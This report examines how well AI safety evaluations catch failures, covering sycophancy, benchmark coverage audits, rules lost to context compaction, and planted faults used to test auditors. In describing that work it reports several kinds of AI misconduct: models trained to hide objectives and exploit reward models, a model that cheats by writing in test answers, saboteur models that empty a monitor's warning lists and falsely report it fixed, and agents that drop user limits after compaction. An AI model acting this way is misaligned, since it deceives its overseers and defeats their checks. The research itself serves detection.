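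Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the mismatch from outside the company. The day before the rollback, he told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had "an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic." By then he knew which section to look at, but an auditor in early April would have found other empty or nearly empty rows, such as the one about the pills, and would have had to decide which to fill first. Some of those rows may look empty only because OpenAI ran tests without publishing them, although the company confirmed that it had no tests for sycophancy.

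In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI promised more evaluations based on the Model Spec to find problems other than sycophancy. Eleven months later, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a suite that measures how well models follow the Spec.

Outside researchers had already automated part of this work. *SpecEval* (2025) describes software that turns a developer's written rules into test prompts and uses language models to judge the answers. In an audit of 16 models from six developers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79% of the time on average, but it did worse on some important ones, including those on political manipulation and regulated advice. An average can hide a complete failure on one rule. A model that follows 49 rules 81% of the time and never follows the fiftieth still averages 79%.

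### What audits of published tests have found

Developers rarely publish their full suites, so most large audits cover public benchmarks. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how well people understood the risk each one tests.

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | Fixed prompts that try to make a model break its rules |
| Known but only partly understood | 33 | Automated searches for new prompts of that type |
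| Documented elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | 5 | Worse performance on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | Groups of agents that start to follow one another |

The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative. The last group is bound to be small, since nobody can write a test for a specific risk they haven't thought of. The third group is harder to excuse, because other researchers had already described these problems and safety testers could have read about them.

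Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specify which risks they leave out. For the rest, an auditor has to work this out from the test questions.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 benchmarks with ten categories of risk. It identified each benchmark's main targets by what the benchmark set out to test, which made some risks look better covered than they were. Seven benchmarks had an agent's memory as a main target, the second-highest count after the nine for risks from several agents interacting. All seven test deliberate attacks, such as planting false information, and none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions during ordinary work.

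An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context, the text it can take into account at once. The software around it then replaces that text with a summary, a step called compaction. If the user wrote "ask me before deleting anything" at the start and the summary leaves that out, the agent continues without the rule.

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents lost control in 87% of cases when a summary omitted their limits, but never when they had the full text or a summary that kept the limits. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, in four areas they had selected because failures were common there, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in normal use.

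Ordinary test scores could easily miss the loss of an agent's rules during compaction, when a summary replaces earlier text in its context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For two models with million-token context windows, task performance hardly changed. An agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading its files, but its rules may exist only in the text that the summary replaced.

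Two new benchmarks address the gap. *Governance Decay* (2026) compares the same situation with the safety rule present, compacted, absent or pinned in place, which separates the effect of compaction from that of a long text. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests whether summaries drop a user's side conditions, and offers as a remedy a tool that extracts those conditions. The first appeared in June 2026, soon after the review, so the audit probably did not prompt it.

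Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10. Some disagreement is natural because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, but a developer can't assume that a model that does well on one agent-safety benchmark will do well on another.

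### An audit of the EU's list

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that developers of the most powerful models must evaluate. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared this list with 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that agreed best with the experts, to label the rest.

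On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. (One question could count under several headings.) Five headings had no questions at all:

- evading human oversight
- self-replication or self-improvement
- automated AI research
- collusion with other AI systems
- conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems

Even the high figures overstate what the benchmarks can detect. Of the more than 100,000 questions the audit classified under hallucination, 88,648 come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The audit counted a wrong answer on MMLU as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which its designers built to provoke false statements, accounts for only 738 of the questions. If an update made a model invent court cases during long conversations, its MMLU score might not change.

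The problem grows when auditors combine headings. Prandi and colleagues treat hallucination and bias as components of harmful manipulation, and so report that 88.2% of the questions bear on it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, fall under the heading for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. Whether a regulator thought the risk was well covered would depend on which figure they saw.

The zeros are also limited, since they apply only to the six benchmarks. The review by Li and colleagues includes RepliBench, which tests self-replication, and ColludeBench, which tests secret cooperation between agents, both from 2025. So developers could have run tests for at least two of the five headings. The evidence from Prandi and colleagues supports their conclusion that public benchmarks are insufficient on their own, but it doesn't show what any particular developer measures in private.

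### Deciding which gaps to fill first

A large audit may produce more blank cells than a developer can fill at once. One way to rank the cells is to use Yu and colleagues' correction, which weights the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how often such requests occur. However, two of the four published results for Claude 3 Haiku do not follow from the formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Published result, per 100,000 queries | Recalculated result |
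|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

For example, the formula gives 0.194 × 0.0079 = 0.00153 for violence, or 153 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries. The published results for violence and sexual content match the formula if the two categories' shares of real queries are swapped, so somebody probably swapped them. The table doesn't show whether the swap is in the calculation or in the column of shares.

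Because of the error, a developer relying on the published results would start with violence, while the formula and the printed shares put sexual content first. Yu and colleagues also report that violence leads to about 164 times as many unrefused requests as hate, but with the recalculated figure the ratio is about 22. Their general point that similar refusal rates can hide large differences in exposure still holds.

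Setting priorities by frequency alone would put self-harm last, even though one bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend considering severity too. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

In a trial benchmark on US teenagers' mental health, the researchers also accounted for severity and the number of users. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave answers below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases involving a suicide attempt. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are rough estimates of exposure, and the researchers did not observe harm.

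### Gaps inside a metric

A metric can count as covering a risk in an audit and still hide a problem concentrated in a few subjects. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how much results can differ between subjects. The company randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier then checked for sycophancy, using criteria such as whether Claude was willing to disagree and kept its position when challenged.

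Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The average rate across all subjects other than relationships was about 7%.

An auditor should give sycophancy a separate row for each subject in which it could do serious harm, because a problem in a small subject would have little effect on the overall rate and might not set off an alarm based on it.

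Anthropic looked for reasons why Claude was so sycophantic when giving relationship advice. Users pushed back in 21% of those conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. If pushback accounts for that nine-point difference, six points more pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point, which is very little of the gap between relationship advice and other subjects. Unless pushback has a far stronger effect in relationship conversations, most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the one-sided accounts people give of their partners.

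The company used the patterns it found to write training scenarios. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The test used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This makes it hard for the new model but may also exaggerate the improvement, because if some of those failures were partly chance, the older models would do better on a second attempt too. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. It also used another Claude model to grade the results and checked only a small subset by hand.

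### Failures that are not on the list

A coverage audit can't find a failure missing from its list, so the choice of list matters. For the GPT-4o launch, an audit based on the Model Spec would have found the gap, because the Spec has a section on sycophancy. None of the 22 headings in the EU's code mentions flattery. The closest is probably "misalignment with human intent or values", which is so broad that an auditor could have marked it as covered by almost any test of behaviour.

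Some evidence suggests that drawing on incidents, hazard analyses and pre-mortems together fills gaps that any one source would leave in a list of risks. Li and colleagues knew to look for instructions lost in compaction partly because agents had already lost a user's constraints this way and then taken destructive actions. At Savannah River, later reviews added 112 risks to the 313 that came from pre-mortems.

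The events at OpenAI in July 2026 are another example. The hazard analysis published in June had only one coding agent in its diagram, so an audit based on it would have had no row for hundreds of agents sharing their discoveries. The list that Li and colleagues used includes agents that cooperate to get around their individual limits. An auditor who merged the two lists would have had a suitable row, though the entry is general and doesn't mention cybersecurity evaluations as a place to look.

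A merged list can still miss failures that nobody has noticed and reported, because the people who write hazard analyses and pre-mortems often read the same incident reports that supply the incident lists. A merged list is also longer, so auditors take more time to mark it and are tempted to match risks to measurements by name.

Auditors can also look for risks missing from their list without starting from the list itself. Yu and colleagues describe work that groups a model's outputs by similarity instead of by category. In one case, prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, some about planning an attack and others about role-playing a story. A person still has to examine the groups and recognise a harm, but doesn't have to think of it beforehand.

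### What followed when OpenAI filled the empty row

OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations after the rollback, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results from August of that year. On a fixed set of conversations that could provoke sycophancy, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the faster GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length scored 0.040. In early A/B tests of the faster model, sycophancy in a random sample of answers was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users.

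These figures show that OpenAI began measuring the failure and that its results improved, but OpenAI has not reported a case in which the evaluation stopped a bad release. The company also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This weakens the result on the fixed test, since a model may learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic. The live results are better evidence because they come from real use, but they share some of this weakness if the same scorer judged them.

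Another new test in the same document came closer to catching a failure. Recent models scored almost perfectly on OpenAI's older evaluation of disallowed content, so it no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. OpenAI therefore built a harder set from realistic multi-turn conversations. On this set, the faster GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech. An audit that only matched the names of risks to the names of tests would have missed this problem, because it would have counted the older evaluation as coverage. OpenAI knew about the decline before release but launched the model anyway and promised to improve it.

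OpenAI later filled another gap in its launch checks by creating evaluations for emotional reliance when it updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update and reported that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80%. This is again evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that the tests prevented a release.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown if the company had run them before the April launch. OpenAI could answer this by running its new evaluation on the version it withdrew, but the published comparison uses the most recent GPT-4o instead. If the withdrawn version scored about the same as the versions before and after it, the evaluation should not be marked in the table as covering sycophancy.

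## Planting known failures to measure what is missed

Researchers rarely have an example of a real failure to study, like the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew, so they plant their own. The share of planted failures that testers find is the recall for those failures.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers call this mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as altering a constant or deleting an instruction, and runs the program's tests on the altered copy, called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has detected the change.

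mutation score = mutants detected ÷ mutants that behave differently from the original

The denominator leaves out changes that don't affect the program's behavior. Suppose a program counts up from one and stops when it reaches exactly ten. A mutant that stops at "ten or more" does the same thing, so no test could detect it.

Code coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute, is a quicker measure of a test suite. Tests can't find a fault in code they never run, but they can run a line without checking its result. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) drew 31,000 random suites from the tests of five large Java programs and compared each suite's coverage with its success at detecting mutants.

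Test suites with higher coverage generally detected more planted faults, but they also contained more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was usually low or moderate. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, one measure of the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative.

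The researchers could not inspect thousands of undetected mutants by hand, so they assumed that any mutant the program's full test suite missed was a harmless change. This gave every full suite a perfect score by definition. For Apache POI, they excluded 35% of the mutants this way, probably including some real faults that the suite had missed.

A mark in a coverage audit doesn't show that the tests would detect a failure, just as executing a line of code doesn't show that a test would catch a bug in it. A developer can fill the sycophancy row by adding 50 prompts about flattery, but can only learn whether the prompts detect it by running them on a model known to flatter.

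### Lifting a ban in a team of agents

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 faults in ten systems where several AI agents share tools and pass work to one another. For example, one fault in an airline's customer-service system removes the rule that the agent answering common questions must not change seat bookings. Customers still get their answers, so a test that checks only for a good answer may pass.

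A suite modelled on ordinary task-success benchmarks detected 56% of the faults that changed how the agents worked together and 50% of those that could lead to a forbidden action. A suite modelled on a developer's quick checks detected 72% and 56%. The researchers built both suites from simple rules, so these figures don't describe any company's tests.

The ordinary suites were worst at detecting the removal of an explicit restriction, with a detection rate of 19–28%. In this set-up an agent also needed a separate permission to use the tool, so one barrier remained and no forbidden action followed. The missing restriction is still a hazard in the STPA sense, because one more careless change could cause harm.

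### A model with a hidden objective

Researchers plant a motive in a language model by training it to behave as if it had one, since they can't add a motive by editing one line of code. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal this objective. Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

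*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only send it prompts. The successful teams searched the training data, used unusual prompts to get the model to reveal what it knew, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label. The result suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, so its failure could also reflect its skill or luck.

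Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which could start each attempt without knowing the answer. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic had used the same model while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

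At a success rate of 13%, a clean report is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose half of all models had one and the agent never raised a false alarm. A clean report would then lower the probability of a hidden objective from 50% to about 47%. At a success rate of 42%, it would lower the probability to about 37%.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

One hidden objective is a small sample. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, each in four ways, to make 56 models. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. They then trained the models not to admit what they were doing. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

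| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool in which another model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus records of standard automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Two of these additions made the agent less successful. The honesty tool often led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on them. The agent could also fail to use good evidence. When one model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests, a tool displayed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

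The results on sycophancy are useful for a developer worried about a repeat of the GPT-4o update. From chatting alone, the agent reliably recognised a model that flattered everyone. When a model instead deferred to users who were wrong, the agent recognised this in only 17 of 64 runs, or 41 when it had the records of test conversations.

These success rates don't measure false alarms, because every model had something to find. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor also read answers from a Llama model with no planted quirk. When the model was asked directly, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk only 8% of the time. With two other prompts, it did so about half the time. It usually reported a vague goal that would fit almost any chatbot, such as keeping users engaged. An audit's success rate should therefore be reported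 with a false-alarm rate from clean models.

### Anthropic tests its own audit

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used planted failures to test a lighter version of the alignment audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and used two harmless versions for comparison. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a crashing service that monitored AI outputs. It emptied the service's lists of warning signs and announced that the service was fixed.

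An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote summaries. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The chance of getting all five right by coin toss is 1 in 32.

Without the researcher, the audit would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The scores for individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it was hard to notice among the many other oddities in the averages and the overall summary. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Any developer could do the same with little effort by having someone read the conversations with the worst results as well as the averages.

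This test was easy in that the saboteurs did not try to hide, but unusually hard in that the two harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores if compared with a released model.

### Are planted failures too easy to find?

Somebody has to think of a failure before planting it, and the planting may leave traces that a natural failure would not. Both are reasons to expect auditors to do worse outside the laboratory.

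The best evidence about traces comes from Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found the quirk far more easily after some methods than after others.

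The most realistic method mixed the quirk into data from the model's original training, and it often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the answers of a model that already had the quirk. One tool identified the quirk in 16% of cases for these new models, compared with 41% for models trained directly. A tool that performs well on quirks planted by convenient methods could therefore miss most natural ones.

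Planting can also make a failure harder to find. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite earlier research in which hand-planted software faults were harder to detect than real ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the training used to plant a failure can also damage a language model. One published set of models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave an auditor no reasons when asked. The researchers' own models with planted medical biases showed no consistent pattern. Those with a racial bias revealed more of it if they had kept more of their medical knowledge, while those with a gender bias revealed less of it if they had kept more of their conversational ability.

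Some planted behaviours rarely appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. An auditor who misses a behaviour that seldom occurs has not necessarily done a bad job, just as a test suite isn't flawed for missing a mutant that doesn't change what the program does.

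Some evidence supports using planted faults as substitutes for real ones in ordinary software. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites research in which faults written by language models often broke the same tests as the real faults they imitated. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to measure how well a set of test goals, such as mutants, represents a particular real fault. Auditors of AI models would need a similar comparison before they could use the success rate on planted behaviours to estimate the rate on natural ones. Until then, planting each behaviour in several ways and reporting the lowest success rate is safer than relying on the average.

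Varying the method doesn't help with failures nobody has imagined. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours involves hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Once such a failure has happened, researchers can rebuild it as a test.

### Planting a gap in a plan

No published study appears to have planted a failure to test a pre-mortem, an STPA or a coverage audit. The torpedo experiment and the blind tests of hazard analysis hid real failures from the participants, which avoids the problem of artificial defects but limits researchers to the few well-documented cases. Planted failures would allow many more trials, and the trials would need few resources because all three methods can work from documents.

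To test a coverage audit, researchers could take the description of a good monitoring suite and replace one test with another that has the right name but would not detect the failure. They would count how many auditors still marked the risk as covered. For an STPA, they could delete one notification from a sound design, recreating the gap that caused Google's quota outage. For a pre-mortem, they could write a plan in which two teams each rely on the other to read user complaints. Some participants should receive the unaltered documents so that the researchers can also count false alarms.

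A developer can test its monitoring suite in the same way. Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have trained several copies to flatter users by different amounts, then put them through its evaluations and expert testing alongside unaltered copies. If the managers did not know which copies had been altered, the mildest flattery that led them to block a launch would show how sensitive the process was.

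The A/B test would be harder to imitate, because OpenAI would be giving real users a model it had deliberately made worse. Paid testers who had agreed to this could replace those users, but they might not ask for advice about personal matters such as their marriages. Anthropic's bugs would be easier to imitate, because the company could send 1% of its own test questions to a misconfigured server and check whether any alarm went off, without affecting customers.

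### Estimating the unseen from two lists

It is also possible to estimate how many failures remain unseen without planting any. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch have tags. For failures, two teams search the same system independently and compare their lists:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failures the two teams found, m is the number on both lists, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the first team finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all failures, its 15 are half of a total of 30. The two lists contain 25 different failures, so both teams missed about five.

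The estimate is too low if the teams share assumptions. Suppose the system has 60 failures, but neither team would think to look for 30 of them. Of the other 30, one team finds two-thirds and the other independently finds half. They again find 20 and 15, with 10 in common, so the formula again gives 30. The teams cannot tell from their lists that 35 failures are now unseen instead of five.

Mistaken entries instead raise the estimate. If each team also lists five failures that could never happen, and none of these match, the formula gives 25 × 20 ÷ 10 = 50. Somebody should therefore remove the impossible entries before comparing the lists. The teams must also work separately, so the formula can't be applied to the Savannah River pre-mortems, where later reviewers started from the earlier list.

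In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome applied the formula to hazard lists from two companies competing for a UK Ministry of Defence contract. Both companies had to identify the hazards of equipment for a military land vehicle or similar mobile platform. Independent safety auditors matched the two lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end.

| | Halfway | End |
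|---|---|---|
| Hazards found by company 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards found by company 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found in all | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

The estimated number of hazards missing from both lists, calculated with the formula, fell from 11 or 12 halfway through to about one by the end. By that final estimate, each company had found 85–88% of the hazards, which Caseley and colleagues considered encouraging.

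The final estimate is probably too low. Both companies worked to the same safety standard and used similar methods, including HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. A hazard that the standard and the checklists omitted could easily be missing from both lists. However, the companies were proposing different designs, which pushes the estimate up because a hazard of one design might not exist in the other.

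The result also depends on how strictly an auditor matches the entries. One company listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. If the final auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimate would have been about 55 hazards, with roughly four unseen. A different auditor did the matching each time, so part of the apparent improvement may come from the change of auditor.

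The two companies gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they both found. For two of the other 12, one company's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Differences between the designs, such as one company's use of more toxic materials, explained most of the disagreements.
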